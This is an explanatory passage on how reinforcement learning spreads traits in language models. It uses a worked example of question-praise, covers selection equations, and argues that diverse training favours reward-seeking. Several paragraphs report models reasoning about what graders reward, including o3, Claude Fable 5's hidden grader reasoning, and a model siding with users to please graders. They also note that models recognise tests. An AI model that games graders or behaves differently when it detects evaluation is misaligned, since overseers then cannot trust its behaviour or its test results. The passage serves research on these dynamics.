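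Suppose a model begins 30% of its answers by praising the question. These answers are correct 60% of the time and the others 40%, perhaps because people tend to praise questions they can answer. Training makes every correct answer 1.2 times as likely relative to the wrong ones. The covariance is then 0.0084 and the average $w$ is 1.092, so praise rises by 0.8 percentage points. If training continues until every answer is correct, praise will appear in 0.18/(0.18 + 0.28), or 39%, of answers, even though praise never affected the grade. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their equation closely followed the changes in language models during reinforcement learning.

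How common a behaviour is at the start also matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates the change from one batch of training as

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A}$$

where θ is the logarithm of the behaviour's weight, π is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour, $\bar{A}$ is how far those attempts score above the average, and κη is a constant for the training method. A behaviour in 1% of attempts therefore gains a tenth as much as an equally successful one in 10%. The report found that predictions based on both the starting frequency and the advantage under the reward were more accurate than predictions based on frequency alone.

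Another advantage of seeking reward is that it can work in almost any environment. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works in only one kind can be reinforced by 10 updates, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced by all 1,000. If there were only one kind of task, the trick could be reinforced by all 1,000 too. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a toy model, where reward-seeking can come to dominate from a very low starting probability if training is diverse enough. This fits the grader's growing influence on o3, but Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one run without varying the diversity of its tasks, so their results do not test the idea.

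Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues developed a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It splits the change in how common a trait is into separate, measurable training pressures, and they tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. They hope these measurements will help researchers test what are still mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread.

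The usual way to fix a program that runs right instead of going to the coin is to train it with the coin in more places. This may not fix reward-seeking, because a model that seeks reward will do well wherever the coin is, as long as the grader is accurate. More varied training may even make reward-seeking more common.

These theories describe competition among tendencies without treating any of them as an agent. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends a similarly small unit of analysis, a computation inside the model that influences its actions and can gain or lose influence through training. Praising the question and working out what the grader wants could both be such patterns. Only the second represents an outcome, and even it may be just one component of an agent.

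### What a training signal reveals

Developers may not be able to tell what a system pursues from the signals that train its parts. In an actor-critic system, for example, the critic learns only to predict accurately, while the system as a whole seeks reward. A learner that arises during training may have no separate signal to inspect. In the network of Wang and colleagues, prediction errors train the weights, while the fast learner inside uses rewards that it receives as ordinary input.

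Researchers cannot be certain of a system's goal even when they know the signal that trains the whole system. A program rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right, and the early and late versions of o3 came from the same training run but responded very differently to beliefs about the grader. A training signal is evidence about which behaviours training will strengthen. To learn the trained system's goal, researchers have to change the outcome of an action, or what the system believes about that outcome, and see whether its choices change.

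Evidence from inside a network can also help. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on its model Claude Fable 5, whose unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. The representation therefore contributed to the model's success in training, even when the model wrote nothing about it.

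Behavioural tests become less reliable when a model can recognise them. Højmark and colleagues used invented documents partly because a capable model told in its instructions what a grader prefers may treat that information as a trap. In one of their examples, a model concluded that it should side with the users because the graders would reward that.
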